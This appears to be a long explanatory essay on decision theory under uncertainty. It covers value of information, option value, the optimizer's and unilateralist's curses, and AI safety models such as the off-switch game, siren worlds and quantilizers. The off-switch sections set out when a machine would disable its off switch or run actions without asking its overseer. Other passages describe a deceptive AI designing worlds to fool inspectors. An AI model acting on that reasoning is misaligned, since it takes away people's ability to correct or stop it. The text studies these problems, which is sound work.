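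Deliberational Certainty is the reason for describing options cautiously. Suppose you come across a shrub whose fruit may be blueberries or poisonous tutsan berries. They are blueberries, so you can eat a blueberry. But if you list "eat a blueberry" as an option, your calculation will leave out the risk of poisoning. You should list "eat a berry from this shrub" instead. Leonard Savage represented such an act as a function that assigns an outcome to each possible state, here a pleasant snack if the berries are blueberries and an unpleasant one if they are not.

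The requirements conflict because Deliberational Certainty favours vague descriptions and Cover favours precise ones. In an example Schwarz borrows from Richard Jeffrey, an expert marksman adjusts his rifle to the wind. He can hold it in thousands of slightly different ways, so by Cover he needs thousands of options. But he couldn't become certain, just by deciding, that his joints were at one exact set of angles. Even "raise my arms" fails Deliberational Certainty, since the agent's muscles may have stopped working.

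Some philosophers therefore say that our options are decisions or intentions, such as deciding to raise one's arms. Schwarz answers that a person can be unsure what she has decided, and that "decide to shoot" is still far too vague for the marksman. A person also may not know which decisions she is able to make. If a demon is ready to strike you down as soon as you are about to decide to turn left, you can't make that decision, although you may have no idea that the demon exists.

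Schwarz's own solution comes from robotics. A robot's programmers can give each motor command a label and let the robot learn what usually follows. It may learn, for example, that after one command it moves left 80% of the time and stays put 20% of the time. The robot can be certain which label it has chosen without being certain that it will move. Schwarz thinks human choices have the same structure, although he has to set aside cases like the demon, in which the agent lacks full control over its decisions.

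If he is right, the official can choose to sign an order, but "evacuate the valley" and "open the channel" are not strictly options for her, because the buses may not come and the gate may jam. She has to estimate what will follow from signing, including how she herself will behave. Assigning a probability to her own perseverance is then no different from assigning one to the gate opening.

Schwarz says that people almost always use simplified decision tables, which omit most of what they could do. A traveller at a fork in the road could sit down and try to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but nobody would include this in the table. He thinks these omissions are usually harmless because the missing details would rarely affect the result. The two-row table for the dam is an exception if the agent could have evacuated the valley.

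### Small worlds

Savage had discussed this kind of simplification in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), where he contrasted two proverbs. Taken to its limit, "Look before you leap" means a person should consider every policy she could follow for the rest of her life, in every state the world might be in, and then choose once. "You can cross that bridge when you come to it" means she should deal with one problem at a time. Savage thought the first proverb expresses the ideal behind his theory, but that nobody could follow it even to plan a picnic or play chess.

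People must therefore make decisions in what he called a *small world*, a simplified description of their situation that ignores many distinctions. "The dam would fail" is a single state in the table, but it covers failures by day and by night, with and without warning. Outcomes in a small world are also incomplete. "Twenty people stay behind and drown" doesn't specify what happens to everyone who escapes, which depends on later events and choices.

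A simplification can distort a choice even if it includes every important option. Suppose an evacuation leaves 20 people behind on average, but far more at night, when the dam is most likely to fail. The average is correct, but using it in the table underestimates the expected deaths if people are evacuated.

Savage admitted that he could not state general rules for choosing a small world, and thought the choice might always depend on judgement and experience. This supports much of Chappell's argument that no finite account of how to distinguish options is sure to capture every difference that matters. But anyone who has to choose between acts faces this difficulty, whatever moral theory they hold. Chappell thinks other theories can handle it better because they don't claim to be comprehensive. They can recommend pursuing something good within fixed limits, such as a rule against killing.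 Brooks could use such a rule to reject Dudley's proposal without knowing what else the men could do.

### Options a decent person leaves out

Bernard Williams was uneasy about the man who mentions killing his business rivals, and wrote that some concerns are best embodied in "deliberative silence". Chappell explains that Williams used "morality" to mean a family of theories that seem to rule an act out only at the end of deliberation, whereas a decent person rules some acts out before deliberating.

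The utilitarian's reply is that an option left out of deliberation can still be considered in justification. Chappell objects that a full justification would again require a survey of every option. But to justify a habit of never considering murder, the utilitarian only has to show that murders are very rarely for the best and that people who consider them are too likely to go ahead when they shouldn't, and neither claim requires a complete list of options.

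An expected-utility agent loses less expected utility from the habit when it has good alternatives to drastic acts. Suppose the agent at the dam never considers acts that kill people directly. If it can carry out the evacuation that leaves 20 people behind, it does as well as it would if it also considered the channel. If it can't evacuate at all, it does nothing and expects 300 deaths, whereas with the channel it would have expected 50.

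The habit is also of little use once somebody else has suggested the act. Jim can't avoid thinking about shooting one of the inhabitants, because the captain has invited him to do it, and Williams thinks he probably should accept. Dudley likewise proposed the killing to his companions, who then had to consider it even if they refused.

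## Waiting, investigating and deferring as added options

Stephens wanted to see what daylight would bring before he agreed to a killing. The agent at the dam has a similar option if engineers can inspect the wall before the agent decides whether to open the channel. Suppose the agent can't evacuate the valley, and the inspection costs nothing, ends before the dam could fail and is always accurate. If the engineers find that the dam would fail, the agent opens the channel. If they find that it would hold, the agent leaves the channel shut and nobody dies.

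| Option | Dam would fail if left alone (0.3) | Dam would hold (0.7) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | −1,000 | 0 | −300 |
| Open the channel now | −50 | −50 | −50 |
| Inspect, then decide | −50 | 0 | −15 |

Without the inspection, the agent's best expected utility was −50. The improvement of 35 is the inspection's *value of information*, and it comes entirely from sparing the villagers when the dam would have held.

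An agent that inspects may still take the drastic act, since it has a 30% chance of having to open the channel. Inspecting can also make the drastic act more likely. At a 4% chance of failure, an agent that can't inspect leaves the channel shut and expects 40 deaths. Being able to inspect lowers the expected deaths to 2 but raises the chance that the agent opens the channel from zero to 4%.

### Why free information cannot hurt

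The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an expected-utility agent never does worse, by its own estimate, if it makes a free observation before it chooses. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, explains that Good was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. Ayer had asked why someone betting on a horse called Eclipse should prefer the probability based on more evidence, if a probability is always relative to some body of evidence.

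Good's proof divides each act's expected utility according to what the observation might reveal. Let g(j, k) be the part of act j's expected utility that comes from the cases in which the result is k. An agent that chooses now must pick one act for all results, while an agent that observes first can pick a different act for each. The proof compares the two:

Σ_k max_j g(j, k) ≥ max_j Σ_k g(j, k)

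The left side can't be smaller, because an agent that has made the observation can ignore it and do what it would have done otherwise. At the dam, opening the channel contributes −15 from the cases in which the dam would fail and −35 from the others, while doing nothing contributes −300 and 0. The best single act, opening the channel, totals −50, but choosing the better act in each case gives −15 + 0 = −15.

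An observation has value only if its result might change which act is best. Suppose the engineers are right 90% of the time, whether or not the dam is sound. After an all-clear, the chance of failure is about 4.5%, just under the agent's 5% threshold, so the agent leaves the channel shut. Inspecting then scores −47, an improvement of only three lives. If the engineers are right 80% of the time, an all-clear still leaves a 9.7% chance of failure. The agent would then open the channel whatever they reported, so the inspection has no value.

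Others had the idea before Good. Frank Ramsey sketched a version of the theorem in an unpublished note from the 1920s, which Skyrms describes in *The Value of Knowledge*. Torsell finds a related argument in a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

Skyrms also lists the proof's assumptions. The observation must not change the thing observed. In an Abbott and Costello film, Costello checks that a match is dry by lighting it. Engineers who drilled test holes in a weak dam could similarly weaken it further. The agent must also expect to learn correctly from the result and then choose the best act. Suppose the official from the previous section could open the channel now but not after a bad report. Inspecting would then score −300, because nobody would open the channel if the dam was going to fail.

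The theorem also fails under *evidential decision theory*, which scores an act by how good the outcomes would be on the supposition that the agent does it, even if the act is only a sign of those outcomes and doesn't cause them. Skyrms adapts *Newcomb's problem*, in which someone may take an opaque box alone or also take a visible $1,000. A fairly reliable predictor has put $1 million in the opaque box only if she predicted that the person would take it alone. Suppose she first offers a look inside, and her predictions are just as accurate for people who get this offer. The evidential agent refuses to look because it knows that it would then take both boxes whatever it saw, which would be a sign that the opaque box was empty. The blog post *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the unqualified conclusion "clearly false" and examines the proof's presuppositions.

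### The price of waiting

Information is rarely free in an emergency. Suppose that a dam that is going to fail has a probability q of breaking while the engineers are still inspecting it. The agent then loses all 1,000 people in those cases, and inspecting scores

−0.3 × [50(1 − q) + 1,000q] = −15 − 285q

This is better than −50 only if q is below 35/285, or about 12%. At a 20% risk, inspecting leads to 72 expected deaths, so the agent should open the channel at once. Inspecting is still much better than doing nothing, so anyone who compared only those two options would wrongly choose to inspect.

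In general, a perfect inspection saves the cost c of the drastic act when the act would have been unnecessary, and loses a further L − c when the disaster comes too soon. It is better than acting immediately if

(1 − p)c > pq(L − c)

Larger stakes therefore make a risky delay harder to justify. If the dam threatened a million people and the other figures stayed the same, the agent should inspect only if q were below about 1 in 8,600. A high enough L can favour the drastic act over a short pause to check whether it is needed, even though people often recommend caution when the stakes are high.

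The length of the delay also matters. Stephens asked to wait only one night, which may have been much less dangerous than waiting indefinitely, so he could consistently agree to the killing in the morning. But his request made sense only if daylight might reveal a ship, because no other news would have been useful.

### Why irreversible acts cost more

An irreversible drastic act prevents the agent from using anything it learns later. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and work by the economist Claude Henry in the same year introduced this idea into the economics of conservation. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) restates it for a tract of land that someone can develop now or later. Developing the land now settles its use in both periods, but preserving it leaves the later decision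 open until the benefits are known.

The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, applies the argument to a forest that might contain valuable genetic information. Keeping the forest in both periods is worth 320 if it contains the information and 60 if it doesn't. Keeping it now and clearing it for farmland in the second period is worth 140 either way. Suppose the two possibilities are equally likely and clearing the forest now is worth 210.

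| Policy | Forest proves valuable (0.5) | Forest does not (0.5) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear it now | 210 | 210 | 210 |
| Commit to keeping it | 320 | 60 | 190 |
| Keep it now, then decide | 320 | 140 | 230 |

Waiting is better than either clearing the forest or keeping it for good, although clearing is better if those are the only two options. The OECD measures the *quasi-option value* as the gain from waiting over the better of the two commitments, which is 20. Fisher instead measures it as the gain from keeping the forest and learning over keeping it and not learning, which is 40. Fisher's measure is E[max] − max E, the average of the best results minus the best of the average results. It can't be negative, for the same reason as in Good's theorem.

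The extra value of waiting does not depend on risk aversion. If waiting is already among an expected-utility agent's options, the agent needs no special penalty for irreversible acts, because the score for waiting includes the benefit of deciding later. Adding a penalty would count the lost flexibility twice. If waiting is not among the options, an irreversible act may look best only because the comparison leaves out the flexibility that the act destroys.

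The argument holds only if the agent learns something by waiting. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher considered information that arrives with time whether or not anyone develops the land. If the only way to find out whether a drastic act works is to try it, the agent can't find that out by waiting.

Estimates differ on how much the extra value of waiting matters. According to the OECD, a study of forests in Costa Rica found that it justified some additional conservation, but mattered much less than ordinary questions such as how to value the forests' benefits to other countries. By contrast, in a survey of 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, the cost of committing immediately instead of waiting a year to learn more exceeded 75% of what people were willing to pay.

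Inaction can also be irreversible. The OECD notes that delaying action on climate change avoids unrecoverable spending but allows warming that may be just as permanent. Both the villagers' deaths and a collapse of the dam would be irreversible. Inspecting keeps both choices open only while the dam stands, so the agent can't decide just by choosing whichever option looks least permanent today.

### A machine with an off switch

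An agent can also get information by leaving the decision to someone who knows more. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) use this idea in *The Off-Switch Game* to study when a machine would let a person turn it off. A machine that is certain of its goal usually has a reason to prevent this because, as co-author Stuart Russell has pointed out, it can't achieve the goal once it is off.

In the game, a machine is considering an act that has utility U for a person. It aims to maximise that utility but doesn't know what U is. It can act without permission, for example by disabling its off switch, or it can switch itself off, which has utility 0. Its third option is to tell the person what it proposes and wait for them to either allow the act or turn the machine off.

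Suppose first that the person knows U and always chooses correctly. She allows the act if U is positive and stops it if U is negative, so deferring yields whichever is larger, U or 0. In every case this is at least U and at least 0, and its average must therefore be at least as high as the average of either:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Deferring is strictly better if the machine thinks U could be either positive or negative, for example +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this result to the theorem about free information, because the machine learns from the person's decision whether the act is good.

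| Option | Act would be good (0.6) | Act would be bad (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act without permission | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to the person | 10 | 0 | 6 |

The machine acts when it has only the first two options, but defers if it can, even though it thinks the act is more likely to be good than bad.

### When the person can be wrong

If the person gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether the act is good or bad, deferring scores 0.6 × 10(1 − e) − 0.4 × 10e, or 6 − 10e. The machine should defer only if e is below 0.4, which is also the chance that the machine would be wrong if it acted. When the possible gain and loss are equal, the machine should defer only to someone less likely to be wrong than it is.

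Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a more general formula for a machine whose beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of deferring over the machine's next best option is

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the person allows an act with utility U, and π′(U) is how fast that probability rises with U. Pr(C) is the probability that the person overrules the machine's best guess. The first term is large if the machine is very uncertain and the person's decisions depend strongly on U. The second term is the loss the machine would expect if the person overruled it at random. If her decision doesn't depend on U, π′ is zero and the machine gains nothing by asking.

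This explains why some exceptions to deference are reasonable. A driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the toddler turn it off. But a machine that is wrongly certain of its estimate will also refuse to let a competent adult turn it off. Suppose it assigns the act a 99% chance of being good when the true figure is 60%, and the person errs 5% of the time. By the machine's estimate, acting scores 9.8 and deferring 9.4, so it acts. With the correct probability, acting scores 2 and deferring 5.5.

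Designers can't solve this problem just by making the machine less confident. In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a machine with more uncertainty than its evidence warranted was more likely to defer but less useful. This loss of usefulness was greater when the machine had more acts to choose from, because it also had to decide which one to propose. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to arbitrary beliefs and patterns of human error, and shows that the machine's choice depends on only five statistics.

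The original game also assumes that asking does not reduce utility. Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave showed in 2022 that its main results require this assumption. With a person who never makes mistakes, the machine in the example would act without permission if asking reduced utility by more than 4.

### When the machine knows something the person does not

In the original game, the person knows everything the machine knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its main example, a person wants a machine to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of the operating system, and only the machine knows whether the code it has obtained is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

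| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the machine always asks, the person learns nothing about the code from being asked. She should refuse on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, where it is worth 2, for an expected payoff of 1. They do better if the machine runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The person can then infer that the code is modern whenever the machine asks, and she still makes the same choice on each version. The expected payoff rises to 7/4, even though the machine sometimes bypasses a perfectly rational person whose interests it shares.

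Garber and colleagues prove that a machine can always defer without loss if the person knows everything it knows, and never has to defer if it knows everything she knows. Between these extremes, giving the person more information can make the machine defer less. In another version of the example, the machine always asks when the person can see only the first digit of her version number. When she can see the whole number, the machine runs one type of code without asking, and the expected payoff rises from 1 to 4/3.

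More deference thus does not always mean better decisions. The natural remedy is for the machine to report what it has seen. If it could tell the person the type of code in the first example, she could run the code only in the two cases where it helps, for an expected payoff of 2. Garber and colleagues show that a machine that can communicate everything it has observed can always defer without loss. But when a machine can communicate only part of what it has observed, letting it communicate more, but still not everything, can make it defer less.

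### Fully updated deference

In the original game, the person is the machine's only source of further information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if there are other sources, the machine may have a reason to disable its off switch, learn about U from them and then decide for itself. In the example, a machine that could discover U this way without losing any utility would score 6. Deferring to a person who errs at rate e scores 6 − 10e, so even a very small error rate would lead the machine to bypass her.

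A related objection, known as the problem of *fully updated deference*, applies even if the machine never discovers U. Suppose it has studied the person well enough to predict her answer, and has already taken that answer into account. It still thinks the act has a 60% chance of being good. Asking her gives it no new information, so deferring can't score higher than the better of acting and switching off, which is 2. If the machine predicts that she would turn it off, deferring scores 0, so the machine acts against her wishes. It no longer has a reason to defer, even though it is as uncertain about U as it was in the original example.

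The objection exposes a weakness in relying on uncertainty to keep a machine under control. Uncertainty gives the machine a reason to defer only while it can learn something useful from the person's decision. Designers may want it to respect the off switch even after that, in case its model of her is wrong in a way it can't detect. Some people may also think that a decision belongs to the person it affects, even if she isn't the best judge of it. Parker had a claim to be consulted about his own death whether or not he knew more than Dudley about passing ships. An expected-utility machine will respect such a claim only if its utilities give weight to doing so.

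### Deferral without a reason to wait

People sometimes defer because they can't choose between two good options. *Decision Conflict, Power Logit, and the Deferral Outside Option* (Gerasimou, 2026) cites research in which some doctors were willing to prescribe the only available drug for a condition but prescribed nothing when a second drug was available. It also cites patients who put off choosing between treatments, which often harmed their health. The doctors' choices violate contraction consistency (α), because they chose to prescribe nothing when they had two drugs but not when they had one, although they could have prescribed nothing in both cases.

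Gerasimou models such behaviour by giving each option a a positive value u(a). The probability that a person chooses a from a set A is

P(a, A) = [u(a) / Σ u(b)]^k

where the sum runs over all the options b in A, and k is at least 1. Any remaining probability is the chance that the person defers. If k is 2, the person behaves as if she assessed the options twice and chose one only if it came out on top both times. She always takes a single option, but with two equally good ones she has a 1/4 chance of choosing each and a 1/2 chance of deferring. With ten equally good options, she defers 90% of the time.

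Adding options can therefore make deferral more or less likely. In Gerasimou's example, a person choosing between options worth 10 and 0.1 defers about 2% of the time. Adding an option worth 9.9 raises this to 50.5%, and then adding one worth 100 lowers it to 29.2%. The model often fits data from an experiment on choosing films better than standard models do. It also implies that people with two or more options always have some chance of deferring, which Gerasimou admits is not true of every situation.

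Deferral in this model need not bring new information, and it can be disastrous. Suppose an official who fits the model with k = 2 has an evacuation plan that would lead to 8 expected deaths. With only that plan, she carries it out. If she gets a second plan that is just as good, she has a 1/2 chance of putting off the decision. If putting it off means doing nothing until it is too late, with 300 expected deaths, then adding the second plan raises the expected number of deaths from 8 to 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 300 = 154. An expected-utility agent would carry out one of the two plans, and the expected number of deaths would stay at 8.

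A machine that defers to such a person should allow for the chance that she will not answer. If the two plans are equally good, the machine would do better to propose one and ask only for permission, since under the model she always accepts a single good option. But she would then be choosing between that plan and nothing, and if the machine has misjudged the plans, she may approve the worse one without learning that there was another.

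## Estimation error and the search for better options

Most of the calculations so far assume that the agent knows how good each option is. A real agent has to estimate this, and some of its estimates will be too high. If it picks the option with the highest estimate, it will tend to pick one it has overestimated, and the overestimate tends to grow with the number of options it compares. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*.

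James Smith and Robert Winkler illustrate the optimizer's curse with three options that are all really worth 0, whose estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so an agent that takes it at face value will be disappointed by that amount on average. With thirty options, the average disappointment is about 2, according to Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence*, as quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

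The effect is weaker when some options are much better than others. If the true values of the three options are one standard deviation apart, the agent picks the best one 73% of the time and its average disappointment is 0.54. Smith and Winkler first gave this last figure as 0.22, but their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) traces that number to a mistake in their simulation. If the values are three standard deviations apart, the agent picks the best option 98% of the time and its average disappointment is 0.07.

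### One mild option and ten drastic ones

Suppose an agent knows that a mild option is worth exactly 0. Every drastic option is really worth −2, but the agent's estimates of them have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5. With one drastic option, the agent overrates it by more than 2, and therefore picks it, 34.5% of the time. With ten, it overrates at least one by that much, and therefore picks a drastic option, about 98.5% of the time (1 − 0.655^10). The highest of the ten estimates averages about 5.7, so the agent typically expects a large gain from an option that is really worth −2.

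The agent underrates each drastic option as often as it overrates it, so it has no bias towards drastic options. But it never picks one that it has underrated. If its estimates were correct, it would choose the mild option no matter how many of these drastic options it had.

The calculation depends on the errors being independent. Ten versions of one act, such as opening the relief channel for slightly different lengths of time, would share most of their error, and the probability of picking a drastic option would stay close to 34.5%. The agent also benefits from added options that it understands well. If it had a second mild option that it knew to be worth 3, it would pick one of the ten drastic options 82.2% of the time instead of 98.5%.

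A post on a statistics blog, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), points out that the curse makes estimates overoptimistic but doesn't mean the optimiser decides badly. If the errors are equally large for every option, and the agent has no other reason to favour any of them, the option with the highest estimate is still the best bet. The agent above chooses badly because it knows the value of the mild option exactly and the values of the drastic ones only roughly.

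A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives a similar example with boxes of gold coins. One box is accurately labeled 50. The labels on nine others are off by the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die, and the highest label is 60. All nine contain 45 coins, so someone who picks the box labeled 60 gets five fewer coins than the accurately labeled box holds. Drastic acts may often resemble the nine boxes, since people have seldom tried them and have little evidence about how they turn out.

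### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence about an option's value and combine it with what the agent believed beforehand. Suppose the agent expects the true values of drastic options to follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation τ, and its estimates have normal errors with standard deviation σ. By Bayes' rule, it should adjust an estimate V to

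m + [τ²/(τ² + σ²)] × (V − m)

This *shrinks* the estimate towards m, and does so more when the errors are large compared with the real differences between options. An agent that expects drastic options to be worth −2 on average, with a standard deviation of 2.5, should move only a fifth of the way from −2 to its estimate. It will then prefer a drastic option to the mild one only if its unadjusted estimate is above 8.

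The table shows how often each of four agents picks a drastic option when every drastic option has a true value of −2 and the actual standard deviation of the estimation errors is 5.

| What the agent assumes | Estimate needed to pick a drastic option | With one drastic option | With ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its estimates are correct | Above 0 | 34.5% | 98.5% |
| m = −2, τ = 2.5, σ = 5 | Above 8 | 2.3% | 20.6% |
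| m = −2, τ = 2.5, σ = 2.5 | Above 2 | 21.2% | 90.8% |
| m = 0, τ = 2.5, σ = 5 | Above 0 | 34.5% | 98.5% |

The third agent thinks its errors are half as large as they are, so it loses most of the benefit of shrinkage. The fourth shrinks its estimates as much as the second does, but towards 0, the value of the mild option. An estimate of 10 falls to 2, which is still above 0. This agent therefore expects less from drastic acts but picks them just as often as the agent that makes no adjustment. Shrinkage prevents drastic choices here only if the agent already believes that drastic acts usually do more harm than good.

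The formula doesn't include the number of options. If the agent is right about m, τ and σ, its adjusted estimates are accurate on average even for the option it picks, so it needs no further correction for having compared many options. But several readers of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* doubted that an agent would know these quantities. One asked which prior to use, and another objected that the adjusted figures are also estimates and could be wrong too.

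An agent can learn about m from its estimates, as statisticians do when they fit hierarchical models. In the example, the average of the ten estimates will usually be within about 1.6 of the true value of −2, and with a thousand drastic options it would usually be within 0.16. A longer list of options can therefore help an agent that considers all its estimates together, while harming one that looks only at the highest. Averaging doesn't remove an error that all the estimates share. If the agent's model of the world makes every drastic act look 5 units better than it is, the average will also be 5 units too high.

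The same bias can make waiting look too attractive. *The optimizer's curse* describes a decision tree in which an agent first learns which situation it is in and then chooses between two acts. If the agent estimates the value of both acts in every situation, takes the higher estimate each time and averages the results, it will overestimate the value of the tree. An agent that uses this method to decide whether to inspect the dam will overestimate what it can gain by deciding later.

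### Several agents and one act

A drastic act can also go ahead because several agents have judged it and the most optimistic one is free to act. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine twenty nations that could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate aerosols. Nineteen decide against it, but one thinks the benefits outweigh the drawbacks and releases the aerosols, which cools the planet.

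In their model, each of N agents wants to carry out an act only if its true value V is positive. Each sees V plus an independent error with cumulative distribution function F. The probability that at least one of them acts is

P = 1 − F(−V)^N

If V is −1 and the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1, a single agent acts wrongly about 16% of the time, and at least one of four does so about half the time. If V is −2 and the standard deviation is 5, at least one of ten agents carries out the act 98.5% of the time. So ten officials who each assess one drastic act are as likely to end up with a drastic act as one official who assesses ten.

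Bostrom and colleagues stress that this happens even if every agent cares only about the common good. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, who imported one or two dozen rabbits to Australia in 1859, reportedly saying that a few rabbits could do little harm. Many other people could have done the same, but one was enough to start an infestation that destroyed large areas of farmland.

The bias is reversed when any agent can block an act. If five officials must all approve an evacuation, the most pessimistic one decides, and the evacuation may not happen even though it is the best option. Giving more people a veto therefore makes drastic acts less likely, but it also makes the alternatives harder to carry out.

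Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity*, which says that agents in this position should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to remove the bias. An agent can follow it without talking to anyone, by working out the act's expected value given its own estimate and the assumption that all the others decided against acting. Suppose that true values and errors both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A single agent should act whenever its estimate is above 0. With two agents, each should act only above 0.54, and with four, only above 1. The threshold rises because the other agents have evidence about the same act, and their failure to act suggests that their evidence is unfavourable.

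Since few people can make this calculation, Bostrom and colleagues also suggest simpler rules, such as deferring to the law or holding a majority vote among those who could carry out the act. But the result of a vote can depend on when it is held. In the lifeboat, a majority of the three men strong enough to kill Parker opposed doing so on the night of 24 July but favoured it the next morning, when Stephens gave in. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge there may be a moral reason to include everyone the act would affect, and Parker's vote could have produced a tie.

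Bostrom and colleagues also raise an objection from history. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was, although most people with access to them presumably thought that nobody should leak them. A reply to their paper, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, takes their discussion of such cases as a concession that history doesn't support the principle. Bostrom and colleagues answer this objection by suggesting that people may remember mavericks' successes better than their failures. They add that if other pressures already make people too deferential, the curse may bring the amount of unilateral action closer to the best level. This second answer is sound, but it means that an agent must know how strong those other pressures are before it can tell whether to conform. The case for conformity is strongest for irreversible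 acts, because nobody can correct a mistake afterwards.

### Siren worlds

The errors so far have been random. Armstrong's *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* considers errors concentrated in the options that score best. In the paper's thought experiment, people can search through all possible futures, inspect each one and choose the one they like most. A *siren world* looks irresistible on inspection but conceals terrible suffering. Armstrong first supposes that a malicious AI designs such a world to deceive the inspectors, then points out that a wide enough search would find one without a designer, because any possible siren world is already among the options.

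A *marketing world* is one that scores as high as possible on the inspectors' criteria, whatever it is like in other respects. It needn't hide anything. Armstrong compares a world of people who are happy and free with a world of puppets whose controller can make them appear to feel anything. If an observer ranks the two by outward signs of happiness, the controller can always arrange a higher score, because people who are really happy don't spend their time proving it. Adding more checks doesn't solve the problem, because the search will then favour worlds that pass those checks too.

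The more options an agent examines, the more likely it is to pick a siren, an option that is disastrous but scores higher than everything else. If one option in a million is a siren, an agent that examines a thousand options at random and takes the highest-scoring one has a 0.1% chance of picking a siren. With a million options the chance is 63%, and with ten million it is over 99.99%. Shrinking the scores with the formula above doesn't help, because the siren still scores highest. An agent that knew about sirens could treat a very high score as a warning, but only if it knew in advance roughly how high a good option can score.

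Armstrong proposes making the search less thorough. The agent could choose at random among all the worlds that look acceptable. If one option in a hundred looks acceptable, the chance of picking a siren is 1 in 10,000, however many options there are. The agent could also take the first acceptable world it finds, a suggestion Armstrong credits to a commenter, or consider only the futures that would result from 25 important yes-or-no decisions. That leaves 2^25 futures, or about 33 million. Armstrong thinks these are unlikely to include a marketing world, as long as none of the decisions puts an AI in charge that is itself trying to impress the inspectors. But nobody knows how rare marketing worlds are, so 33 million futures may still be too many.

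One commenter objected that the thought experiment was too abstract because nobody can search through possible universes. Armstrong replied that people might well ask an AI to simulate the results of its plan and then approve or reject what they see. The AI would then do the searching, and people would see only the option it ranked highest.

### Leaving options out

An agent can't choose an option it never considers, even one it would have greatly overrated. A chess program that considers only legal moves will never bribe its opponent or tamper with the clock, and it can still play far better than any human. In the example with ten drastic options, an agent that considered only the mild option would always get 0, while the agent that compared all eleven would lose nearly 2 on average.

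The restriction works well in chess because the effects of a legal move stay on the board, but the effects of most acts are not confined in this way. If the official at the dam may sign any document but may not open the relief channel, she can still sign an order for someone else to open it. To exclude a drastic result, one has to predict which permitted acts would lead to it, and those predictions can be wrong too. A restriction also excludes the rare drastic act that really is best.

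### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a compromise between considering every option and excluding some outright. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes her proposal, a *quantilizer*, which starts from a trusted probability distribution γ over acts, such as how likely a person is to do each one. It ranks the acts by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q, measured by their probability under γ. If q is 0.1, it picks from the best tenth of what a person might do. If q is 1, it imitates the person, and as q approaches zero it behaves more and more like a maximiser.

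MIRI gives the example of an AI told to reduce cancer. A maximiser might do so by making people die of something else first. People hardly ever treat cancer that way, so γ gives such plans very little probability and a quantilizer is unlikely to choose one.

Picking from the top tenth makes an act at most ten times as likely as it was under γ. If c(a) is the harm an act does that the agent's utility function leaves out, and c is never negative, it follows that

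E_quantilizer[c] ≤ E_γ[c]/q

so the expected harm is at most ten times what it would be if the agent simply drew an act from γ. Taylor also proved that no other rule that keeps to this limit on harm achieves a higher expected utility.

The bound doesn't depend on the number of options. Suppose a person in the agent's position would do something drastic 1% of the time. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 will then do something drastic at most 10% of the time, even if it overrates every drastic act. Discovering a thousand more drastic acts doesn't change this bound if the person would still do something drastic only 1% of the time. With q = 0.01, however, the bound rises to 100% and gives no protection.

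*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies the idea to an agent whose reward signal is wrong in some states. In the simplest version, the agent finds all the states whose observed reward is above a threshold, picks one at random and stays there. Its average loss per step is close to zero if only a small fraction of states are corrupt. Randomising helps when the corrupt states are the ones a maximiser would prefer, as siren worlds are, but would achieve nothing if they were scattered at random.

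MIRI warns that the method depends heavily on the choice of γ. The bound is also relative, so if people often do harm in some situation, a quantilizer may do up to 1/q times as much. Taylor showed that quantilizers behave poorly when they choose repeatedly. With q = 0.1, each choice can make an act ten times as likely, so six choices can make a sequence of acts a million times as likely as it was under γ. A ruinous plan that a person would carry out one time in a million could then become almost certain.

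The distribution a quantilizer samples from matters more than the randomness of its choice. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) analyses several decision rules, including quantilizers that sample from a uniform distribution over the options. A uniform distribution lacks the protection of favouring what humans usually do, and if most of the high-scoring options are drastic, the agent will usually pick a drastic one. But it's unclear how to give a real system a trusted distribution. *Quantilization*, a reference page last edited in 2024, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. In a discussion in the newsletter of the research group Forethought, an author of a rival proposal for risk-averse AI says that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

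### Agents with random desires

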